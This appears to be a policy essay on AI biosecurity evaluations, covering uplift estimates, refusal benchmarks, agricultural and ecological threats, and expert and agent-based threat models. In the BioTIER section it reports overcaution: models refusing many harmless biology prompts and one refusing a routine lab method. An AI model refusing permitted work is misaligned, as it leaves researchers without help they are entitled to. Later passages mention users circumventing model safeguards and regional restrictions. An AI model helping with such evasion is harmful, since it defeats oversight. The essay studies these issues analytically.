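Righetti made separate estimates for biologists with laboratory PhDs, people with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and everyone else. He drew on past attacks, interviews, and a survey of 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Where direct evidence was missing, he used reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with better data. For example, he estimated how long a would-be attacker would persevere from how long earlier terrorists had spent preparing, then checked the answer against studies of dieting, New Year's resolutions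 and gym membership. His working assumption is that about half of the people still trying drop out each time the required effort doubles.

Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without further help from AI. He then supposes that, in a controlled trial, an AI system adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. He also supposes that it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. If nobody adds safeguards, the yearly chance rises to about 1.0% and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. If AI also helped people to find new viruses, he would expect around 50,000 deaths a year.

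In the first of these AI scenarios, the number of people able to make a virus grows elevenfold while the risk grows only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that people without PhDs are individually less likely to attempt an attack. But there are so many of them that people with bachelor's degrees account for well over half of the risk on his central figures, which is a good argument for the industry's interest in novices.

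The estimate also depends on how the factors combine. If the only change were that 10% of science graduates could succeed in the laboratory, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million were also willing to try each year, expected deaths would exceed 100,000 a year. A laboratory trial can measure how many graduates could succeed, but not how many would be willing to try.

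Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%, and for expected deaths from about 1,200 to 305,000. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their median was 0.1% a year without the AI advance and 0.6% with it, close to his, though some of the individual ranges did not overlap. The reviewers had read a draft of his reasoning before they answered, and Righetti acknowledges that this may have anchored them, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

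The 1.0% figure applies only if a laboratory trial shows a large effect. In a 2025 trial, novices with AI did not do significantly better overall. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that models at the time often gave incorrect advice (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

### Threats outside the estimate

Righetti estimated the risk from a single pathway, so his result cannot show that other pathways matter less. He calls his scenario "just one narrow AI biological misuse pathway" and writes that other threat models "require separate analysis". His chart of possible scenarios includes attacks on crops, accidental releases and teams with budgets in the billions. He suggests reading his figure as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with these abilities.

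His comparison of epidemics with other attacks also compares human deaths. It gives a company reason to test for epidemics before smaller attacks on people, but it doesn't cover a cattle disease that ruins farmers without making anyone ill. Whether to weigh such losses against deaths is a separate dispute.

Still, the report sets a useful standard for anyone who wants to add a scenario. A similar model of crop disease would need estimates of how many people could cause an outbreak, how many would try, how far it would spread and what it would cost. Some of those numbers may be easier to find than Righetti's, since farmers and governments have long dealt with natural outbreaks.

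### Scarce testers and unclear triggers

Every new scenario needs people who can write the test and judge the answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts by hand for one SecureBio benchmark, and that each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. Trials with human participants are harder still, and the paper calls them "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". OpenAI relied on only two experts for its recent red-teaming exercise on new biological threats.

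This is a strong reason not to ask the same few virologists to cover everything, but a weaker reason not to consult plant pathologists or veterinarians, because the companies make little visible use of them in their tests now. Adding them would take money and staff time but would not take a virologist away from a pandemic test.

A company also has to know how it will respond to the result. Pannu and colleagues favour if-then rules that fix both the threshold and the response in advance. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* illustrates the alternative, improvising a response, with an example from computer security. After Anthropic publicly released its Claude Fable model, US officials became concerned that users could get around its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew the model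 worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions.

SecureBio expects a clear danger threshold to be harder to set for biology than for cyberattacks. An AI model can attack a computer system directly, but a person still has to do the physical work in a biological attack, so the danger will probably grow gradually. Concentrating on one scenario still makes a threshold easier to set. Righetti's threshold of 10 percentage points may be wrong, but a trial could show whether a model had reached it. No comparable figure exists for "harm to ecosystems", and a company that adopted a dozen loosely defined scenarios might find that at least one was always triggering a warning.

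A clear trigger can still be broad. SecureBio itself calls for standard tests across diverse biological risk factors, so that a score means the same thing for every model.

### What refusals cost biologists

Refusal training and filters also block biologists who have good reasons for asking. For this reason, Pannu and colleagues urge evaluators to use "a scalpel rather than an ax". Righetti likewise concludes from his figures that safeguards should be targeted rather than broadly restrictive.

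BioTIER gives some idea of the cost, because it measures both kinds of mistake. Its prompts fall into three tiers:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 prompts on the narrow set of topics that SecureBio considers most dangerous. A model should refuse them for general users.
- *Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern* has 149 prompts. A model should refuse these for the general public but answer them for researchers whose identity and purpose somebody has checked.
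- *Related Biology* has 144 prompts that are harmless, including many that come close to a dangerous subject. A model should always answer them.

Marshall and colleagues gave every prompt to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but the few that refused too many included the most cautious models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the highest share of prompts on the two higher-risk tiers (96.4%) and answered the lowest share on the harmless tier (76.3%). Claude Opus 4.7 was similar, refusing 95.5% of the higher-risk prompts and answering 78.7% of the harmless ones.

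Most of the questions these two models refused were near the boundary, such as harmless ones about virology or biosafety. Companies can also make a model stricter without making it refuse many more harmless questions. After a change in its safeguards, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the higher-risk prompts, up from 45.5%, and answered nearly as many harmless ones as before. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the trade-off "real but bounded".

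One model refused harmless prompts much more often in the autumn. On 29 October, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of them, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the higher-risk prompts. SecureBio traced the difference to the filters around the model, and Anthropic had been working to reduce false alarms. The improvement apparently caused almost no loss of safety as BioTIER measures it, so much of the earlier over-refusal was avoidable. Even so, the model still refused more than four in ten harmless prompts in November.

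These percentages overstate the trouble an average biologist would have, because SecureBio deliberately included questions near the boundary. Other models do far better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, reports that Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts.

Individual researchers have described their experiences with refusals. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a scientist and a colleague asked six models to explain a laboratory method used in clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes in patients' samples by their genetic material. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and the other five answered. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware on using leading AI models for bioengineering in May: "my daily experience is one of frustration".

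Nobody has used such complaints to estimate how much research is lost. A refusal may delay a biologist by two minutes while they switch to another model, or it may end a line of research, and BioTIER counts both the same way.

Supporters of a narrow focus fear that more threat models would mean more of these refusals. Since Anthropic's filters follow its threat models, adding livestock and crop disease could lead to vets, agronomists and plant breeders getting the refusals that virologists get now. However, BioTIER's prompts already include livestock viruses and crop diseases, so SecureBio evidently thinks a model can be careful about agriculture and still answer harmless questions.

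Testing a model does not by itself block anyone's questions. A company could measure what its model knows about crop disease, find little cause for concern and leave the filters alone. Researchers would be hindered only if the result were bad enough to require new safeguards, and in that case the company would have found a danger it had not known about.

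## The case for testing threats to animals, crops and ecosystems

Agricultural security specialists and many biologists think AI developers make a serious mistake by leaving animals, plants and ecosystems out of their tests. They point first to natural outbreaks on farms, which have cost countries billions without making anyone ill. Lawmakers already take such diseases seriously. *Transboundary Diseases and One Health Approach Implications for Global Health Threats* notes that the European Union's animal health law names five priority diseases, only one of which also infects people. Yet *The urgent need for biosecurity education within the agribusiness sector* still describes farm biosecurity as "often-neglected and forgotten".

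The evidence for testing these threats is strongest on the cost of natural outbreaks. There is much less evidence on deliberate attacks, and almost none on what AI would add.

### Two animal epidemics

On 20 February 2001, British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, at a slaughterhouse in Essex. At least 57 farms were already infected. The epidemic lasted 32 weeks and reached more than 2,000 premises, according to the National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002). The authorities and farmers slaughtered over four million animals to control the disease and another two million for welfare reasons. In mid-April, more than 10,000 vets, soldiers and support staff were working on the outbreak.

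The epidemic cost the public sector over £3 billion and the private sector over £5 billion. Most of the private loss fell outside farming and the food chain, which accounted for only £0.6 billion of it. Tourism and the businesses that depend on it lost between £4.5 billion and £5.4 billion in revenue, because closed footpaths and television footage of burning carcasses kept visitors away. The last case was in September, but the European Commission did not lift its remaining export restrictions until the following February.

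The Treasury nevertheless estimated the net effect at less than 0.2% of gross domestic product, or under £2 billion, because much of the money that people didn't spend in the countryside went to other British businesses. Advocates and sceptics of testing can therefore each cite an accurate figure, since the £8 billion is the total lost by particular people and departments, while the £2 billion is the loss to the country as a whole.

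The auditors also found that the agriculture ministry had prepared for only one scenario, with no more than ten infected premises at any one time. This was reasonable because European guidance recommended that assumption and most outbreaks of the 1990s had been small. The ministry believed its plans would have worked for an outbreak of that size. But because officials had not considered other scenarios, they had given little thought to how a large epidemic would affect businesses outside farming, and they had not formally consulted other departments, local authorities or farmers' representatives on the national plan. AI developers who test mainly for the scenario they consider most important could make a similar mistake. The auditors accepted that no plan could have dealt with everything that happened in 2001.

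African swine fever reached China in August 2018. It kills most of the pigs it infects but does not make people ill. By September 2019, China had 41% fewer pigs than a year earlier, according to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service. *How China's African Swine Fever Outbreaks Affected Global Pork Markets* (Gale, Kee and Huang, 2023) estimates that China lost 27.9 million tonnes of pork over 30 months and that imports replaced only a fifth of that. Pork prices more than doubled, stayed high for 14 months and took more than three years to return to roughly their old level.

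Pork is China's main meat, so this raised the cost of living for nearly everyone there. Consumer prices in December 2019 were 4.3% higher than a year earlier. Official Chinese statistics cited in Haley and Gale's *African Swine Fever Shrinks Pork Production in China* attribute more than half of the rise to pork.

Even the number of pigs that died is uncertain. Official figures for the first year give 13,355 deaths from the disease and about 1.2 million animals culled. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *African swine fever outbreaks in China led to GDP and economic losses*, thought this far too low, partly because small farms rarely report their losses in full. They worked from the production of pig feed instead:

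Missing pigs = fall in yearly pig feed production ÷ feed that an average pig eats in a year

One estimate attributes 43.46 million missing pigs to the epidemic and another 46 million to an earlier ban on pig farming in some areas. Some industry estimates put the deaths at 150 to 200 million.

You and colleagues estimate the total loss at $111.2 billion, or 0.78% of China's gross domestic product (GDP). About three-quarters of this was lost consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they actually pay. The government spent only $364 million on controlling the disease in the affected areas. The total probably overstates the loss to China as a whole, because some of the extra money that shoppers paid went to farmers who still had pigs to sell. The estimate is also sensitive to the assumed price of pork, ranging from 0.42% to 2.07% of GDP under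 the different prices they tested.

National totals also don't show who suffers most. *The Context of Application of Biosecurity for Control of African Swine Fever* explains that many small farmers keep pigs as a form of savings, so a family that loses its herd may lose its emergency reserve as well as its income. *Evaluating Losses Associated with African Swine Fever* estimates direct costs of up to $130 billion for China and its neighbours, with much of the burden on smallholders.

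The effects abroad were milder than some economists had expected. Mason-D’Croz, Bogard, Herrero and their colleagues projected in *Modelling the global economic consequences of a major African swine fever outbreak* that world pork prices would rise by 17% to 85% and that imports would offset half of China's losses. Gale and colleagues found that price rises in the United States, Germany and Spain were brief and much smaller than in China. Trade absorbed part of the shock, and exporters profited from it. The milder outcome is a reason for caution about forecasts of what a deliberate attack would cost, since nearly all of them come from models.

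### When crops fail

Crop disease can kill people by causing famine. A plant disease ruined Ireland's potato harvests from 1845, and about a million people died in the famine that followed, which historians also blame on government policy. A test that counts only direct human casualties would miss deaths like these. A comparable disease today would be unlikely to cause famine in a rich country, which can buy food elsewhere. It would probably raise food prices, and the households and importing countries that already spend most of their income on food would suffer most.

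Disease can destroy more of a crop when the plants are genetically similar. In 1970 a fungal disease destroyed roughly 15% of the American maize crop, much of which was closely related hybrids. At *How the Loss of Agricultural Biodiversity Threatens National Security*, an event held by the Washington think tank CSIS, a speaker recalled an earlier meeting of security specialists. They had all agreed that food security mattered but understood much less about the danger of losing crop varieties, and the speaker concluded that they had been working with "an incomplete picture" of the threats.

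### Thin defences

In September 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked four witnesses how well the country could cope with an attack on its farms. The hearing record, *Surveying the Threat of Agroterrorism* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), contains the most detailed recent public evidence on preparedness.

Asha George, who directs the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, compared federal spending on biodefence for agriculture and for human health. In 2022 the agriculture department spent $700 million on defence against biological threats, and the health department spent $8.4 billion. In 2025 the national stockpile of veterinary supplies received $6.5 million, and the stockpile for human medicine received $980 million, about 150 times as much. These ratios do not show how much either stockpile needs, and most people would expect a country to spend more on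 protecting people than livestock. The agriculture department can also borrow money in an emergency, but that money arrives after an outbreak has begun, when laboratories and vaccine stocks should already be in place.

Marty Vanier, a vet who directs the National Agricultural Biosecurity Center at Kansas State University, described a 2023 survey of emergency managers in 155 counties across 31 states. Offices like theirs would do most of the work in the first days of an outbreak. Nearly half had fewer than five employees, and nearly half had received no briefing on the plans they would have to help carry out. George testified that the federal agriculture department does not share the data it gets from states and farmers with the homeland security centre that is supposed to give early warning of biological events.

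The United States has done more since then, at least on paper. The agriculture department had published a National Farm Security Action Plan two months before the hearing. At a second hearing in February 2026, federal officials described work on border inspection, intelligence, training and research security (Small Wars Journal, 2026). But some basic measures were still missing in 2026. *Agricultural Security Considerations for the U.S. Corn Belt* (Hoard, Williams and Luckey, 2026) recommends designing an emergency system that can reliably reach farmers and agricultural companies in a crisis.

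Georgetown University researchers Ella Busch and Jacob Ware were more pessimistic in a report this autumn. According to Beck (2026) in *The Rabbit Hole*, they consider the country badly unprepared for an attack on its agriculture and describe security at farm facilities as weak and disjointed. They also expect public trust to fall quickly after an attack, since supermarkets tend to hold about a week's supplies.

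Several of these people have an interest in larger budgets, including the university witnesses, whose programmes depend on federal money. HSToday's *U.S. Agricultural Defenses Fall Short Against Rising Agroterrorism Threats, Expert Warns Congress* reported that George told lawmakers, "If the funding disappears, I think we're at risk of being attacked. Period." George gave no estimate to support this prediction. Some of the numbers at the hearing were also imprecise. Daniel Wims, the president of Alabama A&M University, wrote in his prepared statement that an outbreak like Britain's could cost American taxpayers "up to $60 billion", but said "in excess of 60 billion" when he spoke. An older study that Vanier cited gave costs to the state of Kansas of between $36 million and $945 million, depending on which of three scenarios the researchers assumed.

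The budget and survey figures are harder to dismiss, and they support better laboratories, more vets and clearer plans regardless of how likely terrorism is. Vanier made this point when she called nature "the most accomplished terrorist". A serious disease requires the same response whether it arrives naturally, by accident or by design, and the National Security Policy Center's *Food Security as National Security* (2026) adds that officials can rarely tell which while an outbreak is under way. AI tests, however, measure how much a model could help somebody cause an outbreak, and the epidemics in Britain and China arose naturally, without such help.

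### Few attacks on farms

Deliberate biological attacks on agriculture have been rare and, as far as the public record shows, small. Vanier's history of the subject describes how members of Kenya's Mau Mau movement poisoned 33 cattle in 1952, and how Iraq developed and tested a crop disease in the 1980s for use against Iran. Two of her other examples, a cult's contamination of salad bars in Oregon in 1984 and the anthrax letters of 2001, were attacks on people. States have a longer record than terrorists. George told the subcommittee that foreign governments had developed agents against American agriculture during both world wars.

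American politicians often say that agroterrorism has never happened in the United States. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the committee, said in his statement for the hearing that the nation "has not yet suffered an agroterrorism attack" (Thompson, 2025). This is true of large biological attacks, but smaller attacks on agriculture have occurred. *Reaping What You Sow* (Kiesel, 2020) describes how the Ku Klux Klan poisoned the water supply of cattle belonging to Black Muslim farmers in Alabama in the 1970s, and how a group calling itself the Breeders spread a fruit pest in 1989. The first attack used poison rather than disease, and neither did damage on a national scale.

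RAND's 2004 study *Hitting America's Soft Underbelly* devoted part of its analysis to why there have been so few attacks. Since then, writers on the subject have mostly had to argue from how exposed farms are, because there are so few cases from which to learn who attacks them and why. Evidence of interest, such as the documents on farm attacks that US forces found at an al-Qaeda safehouse in 2002, shows that a group considered the idea, but not that it came close to carrying it out.

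The shortage of attacks also makes it hard for advocates of testing to argue both that farms are easy targets and that a capable chatbot would add much to the risk. If farms are as easy to attack as much of this literature maintains, then potential attackers have lacked motive, and a chatbot that made them more capable would change little. If attacks are difficult, a capable model might matter more, but then the warnings about easy targets are wrong.

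### The University of Michigan cases

At the hearing, politicians from both parties cited recent arrests connected with the University of Michigan as evidence of the threat, but these cases mainly show how a smuggling charge can come to be described as terrorism.

In June 2025 federal prosecutors charged two Chinese plant scientists, a couple, with conspiracy, smuggling, making false statements and visa fraud over a fungus that damages cereal crops. One of them worked at a university laboratory in Michigan, and the other had brought samples into the country the previous year. Days later prosecutors charged a third Chinese researcher over undeclared packages of roundworm-related biological material that she had sent to people at a laboratory in the same university. None of the three was charged with terrorism or planning an attack.

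The courts established less than the headlines suggested. The Michigan researcher pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and to lying to investigators. The judge sentenced her to the five months she had already spent in jail, and the government deported her. Her partner was in China and did not stand trial, so the charges against him remain unproved. The third researcher pleaded no contest, received a sentence of time served, and also left the country.

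At the sentencing, the prosecutor spoke of potential for devastating harm but conceded that he had no evidence of evil intent, the Associated Press reported. Roger Innes, a plant scientist at Indiana University who reviewed the evidence for the defence, saw no risk to American farmers. The fungus is already common in the United States, and growers have dealt with it for more than a century. Innes was not neutral, but nobody disputes that the fungus is present in American fields. Biologists still have good reasons to require permits for imported samples, since strains differ and nobody can assess a sample that a traveller has hidden.

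Public descriptions went well beyond this. The subcommittee's chairman, Dale Strong, said the materials could have threatened crops and livestock, and Thompson described a "dangerous agricultural toxin". *How is America handling its agroterrorism challenges?*, from the farm broadcaster RFD-TV, introduced an interview by saying that American agriculture "has been the target of agro-terrorism attacks", and gave the third arrest as the example. The government's farm security plan, which the USDA published while the cases were pending, lists the smuggling of "potential bioterrorism agents" among things foreign countries have done. The Michigan cases should not be counted in estimates of how often people attack farms.

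### Harm without a human patient

Ecological harm is even further from the scenarios that companies test. The clearest example is a fungal disease of frogs and other amphibians. *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele et al., 2019) linked the disease to declines in at least 501 species, 90 of which are presumed extinct. Only about one in eight of the surviving species showed signs of recovery. The worst declines came in the 1980s, but scientists did not identify the cause until the late 1990s.

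Nobody intended these extinctions, and no hospital would have noticed them. Biologists regard them as a harm in their own right. Losing a species can also harm people indirectly, often in ways that take years to trace. Eyal Frank, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied a disease that has killed large numbers of North American bats, which eat insects that damage crops. In *The economic impacts of ecosystem disruptions* (2024), he compared changes in counties after the disease arrived with changes in counties it had not yet reached. Farmers in affected counties used about 31% more insecticide, and infant deaths from causes other than accidents and violence rose by about 8%. Attributing these increases to the disease assumes that nothing else happening at the same time caused them, an assumption Frank tested in several ways.

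Biologists have also warned about mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things could in principle come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth consistently uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that such a bacterium might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants against infection, as well as the natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In the worst case, it would spread through ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

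The 38 authors estimated that making a mirror cell would take at least another decade. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt. They did not object to research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines. Some of them had previously worked towards mirror cells, so well-intentioned researchers were the people most likely to create the danger. The warning rests on theory and experiments on parts of the problem, because the only direct test would be to create the organism.

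A third debate concerns gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring. They can therefore spread through a wild population even if they don't benefit the animals. Supporters hope to use gene drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria or invasive rodents that are wiping out island birds. Critics worry that the changes could affect other species and would be hard to undo once they had spread, possibly across borders.

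Policy bodies have so far urged caution about gene drives without calling for a ban. In 2016 the US National Academies found too little evidence to support releasing gene drives into the environment, but enough promise to justify laboratory research and carefully controlled field trials. In 2018 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity called for case-by-case risk assessment and for efforts to obtain the consent of affected indigenous peoples and local communities. In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild organisms, and adopted a policy on synthetic biology that allows decisions case by case.

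### Why ecological harm is hard to test for

Most biological tests of AI models cover laboratory tasks, and the company assumes that success at these tasks could eventually lead to deaths. This assumption is easier to defend for human epidemics, where doctors know roughly what follows an infection, than for ecosystems, where visible damage may appear decades after the first cause. Even a specialist grading a model's answer about a wild population might not know the right answer.

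Researchers also have no agreed unit for measuring this harm. The amphibian study counts species, while Frank counts insecticide use, money and infant deaths. A company whose threshold refers to "catastrophic" damage would have to decide whether losing 90 species qualifies, and if so, whether losing 20 would. Gene drives make this harder because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. If a mosquito species disappeared from a region, one grader could consider it a public health success and another an ecological loss.

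Farm losses are usually temporary. China's pig herd declined and recovered over 30 months, and economists could add up the cost afterwards. The extinction of a frog species is permanent, so a developer that waits for evidence of damage before tightening its safeguards will be too late. Irreversible harm might justify a lower threshold, but it is not a basis for deciding which test score should count as a warning.

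The hardest problem may be that these threats often involve no attacker. The companies' threat models start with a person who wants to do harm. Neither the amphibian nor the bat disease fits this pattern, and a mirror bacterium or a badly judged gene drive would probably come from a respected laboratory. A model that refused every malicious request could still help with such a project.

Governments have procedures for assessing ecological risks that do not involve an attacker. The Cartagena Protocol, an agreement under the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires risk assessments for certain genetically modified organisms before they cross borders. But each assessment examines one organism and one proposed use. A general chatbot answers questions about thousands of organisms, and its developer usually does not know how users will apply the answers.

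### What AI adds

Much of this literature claims that AI increases the danger but does not measure the increase. Busch and Ware say that AI models without restrictions may help hostile states and terrorists make more effective biological weapons, but Beck's account of their report describes no experiment testing this for agriculture. The evidence in Congress covered budgets, staffing and past outbreaks. The wildlife studies are about natural disease and do not concern AI.

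*Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Frieß and colleagues, 2026) examines how synthetic biology and related technologies, including AI, might create new threats. Citing a "paucity of empirical data", Sabra and colleagues used a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The study involved 13 experts and used interviews, two surveys and two workshops. This is a sensible way to find out what specialists worry about and where they agree, but it can't show what difference an AI model makes, and 13 people are too few to represent every field the study covers. Sabra and colleagues also report that specialists disagree about how dangerous current chatbots are.

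The objection is a good reason to avoid strong conclusions. Nobody has published a trial showing that people with an AI model do better at any task specific to a crop or livestock disease, so no measurements support the claim that AI has made attacks with these diseases more likely. The billions lost in Britain and China help to estimate what an outbreak costs, but not how likely a deliberate one is or how much AI would change that likelihood.

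It is less convincing as an argument against testing. AI companies did not wait for proof of uplift before they tested models on human disease. Anthropic learned how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's written plans by paying for a trial that could have found no effect. A small study of what models know about animal and plant disease would be worth doing if a positive result is plausible and the possible losses are large. Some skills measured by the existing tests probably carry over to agriculture, which makes a positive result more plausible but reduces how much a separate test would reveal.

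Chan and colleagues observe that developers and policymakers have not drawn clear, consistent boundaries around the AI capabilities that create the greatest biological risks. Without them, a company cannot show that it left agriculture out of its tests because the risk was low. It could at least begin testing for crop and livestock disease with the kinds of question-and-answer tests it already uses. Biologists would first have to agree on what to ask before it could do the same for ecosystems.

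## The case for testing other actors and accidents

AI companies could add attacks on cattle or wheat to their tests and still assume the usual attacker, a single person with little training and a deliberate plan. Other critics think these assumptions most need to change. They want tests to cover states, organised groups and trained scientists, and some also want developers to consider accidents.

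### Beyond the lone attacker

Hersman and Nelson (2026) complained in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI safety had become "overly focused" on one kind of attacker, the "lone wolf virus terrorist". Rebecca Hersman formerly ran the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson works on biosecurity policy. Their essay, which TIME published in February, begins with a story that may help explain why officials find this attacker so easy to imagine. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a sealed container of test tubes to a briefing next door to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled properly, and Casagrande said a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

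Hersman and Nelson want companies to keep testing for pandemics, but object that other scenarios get much less attention, even though they consider some of them more probable and still capable of killing many people. Their examples include state programmes, terrorist groups, chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. They think a pandemic test is a poor proxy for these because the technical work differs. They also worry about missed warnings, since someone who asks an AI model about a chemical attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow".

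They give no figures for how likely any of these attacks is, and one of the best-documented cases happened in the opposite order. The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons first, failed, and then turned to the nerve gas it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995, as Sørensen recounts in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (2026). This case is a reason to watch for people interested in several kinds of weapon, but it doesn't show that smaller attacks lead to larger ones.

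Company documents partly answer the complaint. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all have thresholds for experts as well as novices. OpenAI also has four design tests meant to represent an expert, and Anthropic has tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams that included specialists. Anthropic has also looked beyond biology since the essay appeared. In September, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) announced new tests of how well models can help develop conventional weapons, and new filters for requests about high-yield explosives.

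OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds broadly pair novices with known weapons and experts with new ones, so a trained person who wanted to make a known weapon fits neither pairing well. Microsoft's three tiers would cover this case. The case is realistic, since the US Justice Department concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though he died before any trial. None of the published tests represents such an insider.

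### What skilled people gain

The Center for Biosikring og Bioberedskab, Denmark's government centre for biosecurity, also considers trained people the greater concern. An earlier edition of its national assessment of man-made biological threats set out to cover leaks of weapons material as well as attacks. In June 2026 the centre updated the assessment for the first time since 2020. According to Sørensen, it concluded that AI gives people without a professional background only a limited advantage. Competent people gain significantly more, above all in developing new weapons, because they can build AI into specialised research tools and predict the effects of a genetic change before making it.

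The centre expects that chatbots won't be much use to untrained people for some time. Chatbots make mistakes, and only someone who already knows the subject can catch them. Sørensen mentions two studies that the centre cites. In 2023, students at MIT spent an hour with a chatbot, which suggested possible pandemic agents and explained how to obtain them. In a RAND study published in 2024, teams playing attackers wrote plans with or without a language model, and the model made no difference to how workable the plans were.

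Sørensen points out that both studies are old by the standards of this field. The objection about mistakes is much weaker now that GPT-6 Astra far outscores expert virologists at laboratory troubleshooting. Newer models also outperform those in the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The Danish view of the untrained attacker may therefore already be out of date.

The claim about competent people has less direct evidence. Sørensen describes what AI tools can do for a specialist but doesn't describe any trial that compared specialists with and without them. The closest thing to such a trial is Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, which suggests that the model saves specialists time, but not that it lets them do something they couldn't do without it.

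Righetti thinks a well-equipped team gains less from a chatbot than a novice does. This seems to contradict the Danish assessment, but both could be right, because he was discussing known viruses and the Danish centre was most concerned about new weapons. A microbiologist doesn't need a chatbot to explain routine methods, but might gain a good deal from software that searches through more designs than a team could examine by hand.

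The total risk also depends on how many people AI could help. The Danish centre estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in virology that qualifies them for advanced work with viruses. Many millions have a science degree. Even if AI helped each virologist far more than each graduate, the graduates could still account for more of the total risk, as they do in Righetti's estimate. More of the risk would shift to specialists if they could use AI to make something much worse than any known disease.

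In the past, money and training have not been enough for groups seeking biological weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had laboratories and members with science degrees. It attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, all of which failed, according to a reconstruction led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. Islamic State had hundreds of people working on chemical and biological weapons and a budget of more than $10 million a year, but as far as the record shows, it never had a usable biological weapon.

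Sørensen concludes that these groups had enough information but lacked practical skill and organisation. A chatbot that only answers questions would not have solved that problem, but a model that could replace missing specialists might, and tests of organised groups would need to measure whether models can do this. The American weapons programme, which ended in 1969, employed veterinarians, engineers and statisticians as well as microbiologists. The Danish centre thinks current models are far from able to replace such a team.

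Sørensen suspects that novices dominate the tests mainly because they are easy to measure. A tester can give a model to people with no background in biology and see whether they get further than they would with a search engine. Specialists are harder to recruit, and they can do much of the work without help, so a tester needs longer and more difficult tasks to detect any difference.

### Scientists who already use AI

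According to Anthropic, its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help "a sophisticated user" with dangerous research, so it aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. The company can no longer give that assurance for its current models and has placed stricter limits on biological questions in Claude Fable 5 and other recent models.

The September report describes five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also have served a weapons programme. All five involved working scientists, and several had links to state-supported research. Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims. In one case, involving older and weaker models, Anthropic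 judged that Claude had given limited, mostly clerical help.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it regards as adversaries. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These records show that trained scientists, some working for governments, want to use the best models, but not that anyone used Claude to make a weapon. The users in all five cases had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so they are a poor guide to skilled users in general.

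Anthropic prefers to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to users it trusts, since a filter cannot reliably detect a specialist's intent. But vetting can miss people who don't know what their work is for, as Anthropic's own historical example shows. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive work. If a company had interviewed them, they would have given honest and reassuring answers.

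### AI agents and biological tools

Participants at a January workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described two ways AI adds to biological risk. Chatbots spread knowledge to more people, including some who might misuse it. Biological AI tools may increase what experts can do. If the two effects stayed separate, a chatbot developer could concentrate on novices and leave experts to the developers of biological tools.

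AI agents make that division hard to maintain. An agent is a general AI model that can plan a task, operate other software and carry out many steps with little supervision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes what could happen when an agent operates a biological tool. Many of these tools are difficult to use because the user has to know which one suits the problem, prepare the data, often write some code, and interpret a technical result. An agent can help with each of these jobs, and so give an untrained person access to software designed for specialists, without making any advance in biology itself.

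The same agent could help a specialist by combining several tools and searching a larger range of designs. The Forum therefore expects agents to lower the barrier for beginners and extend what experts can do. It also considers a future in which agents carry out parts of the work with little human involvement. A threat model that starts with a novice or an expert fits these cases poorly, because the user's skill has less influence on what the agent can do.

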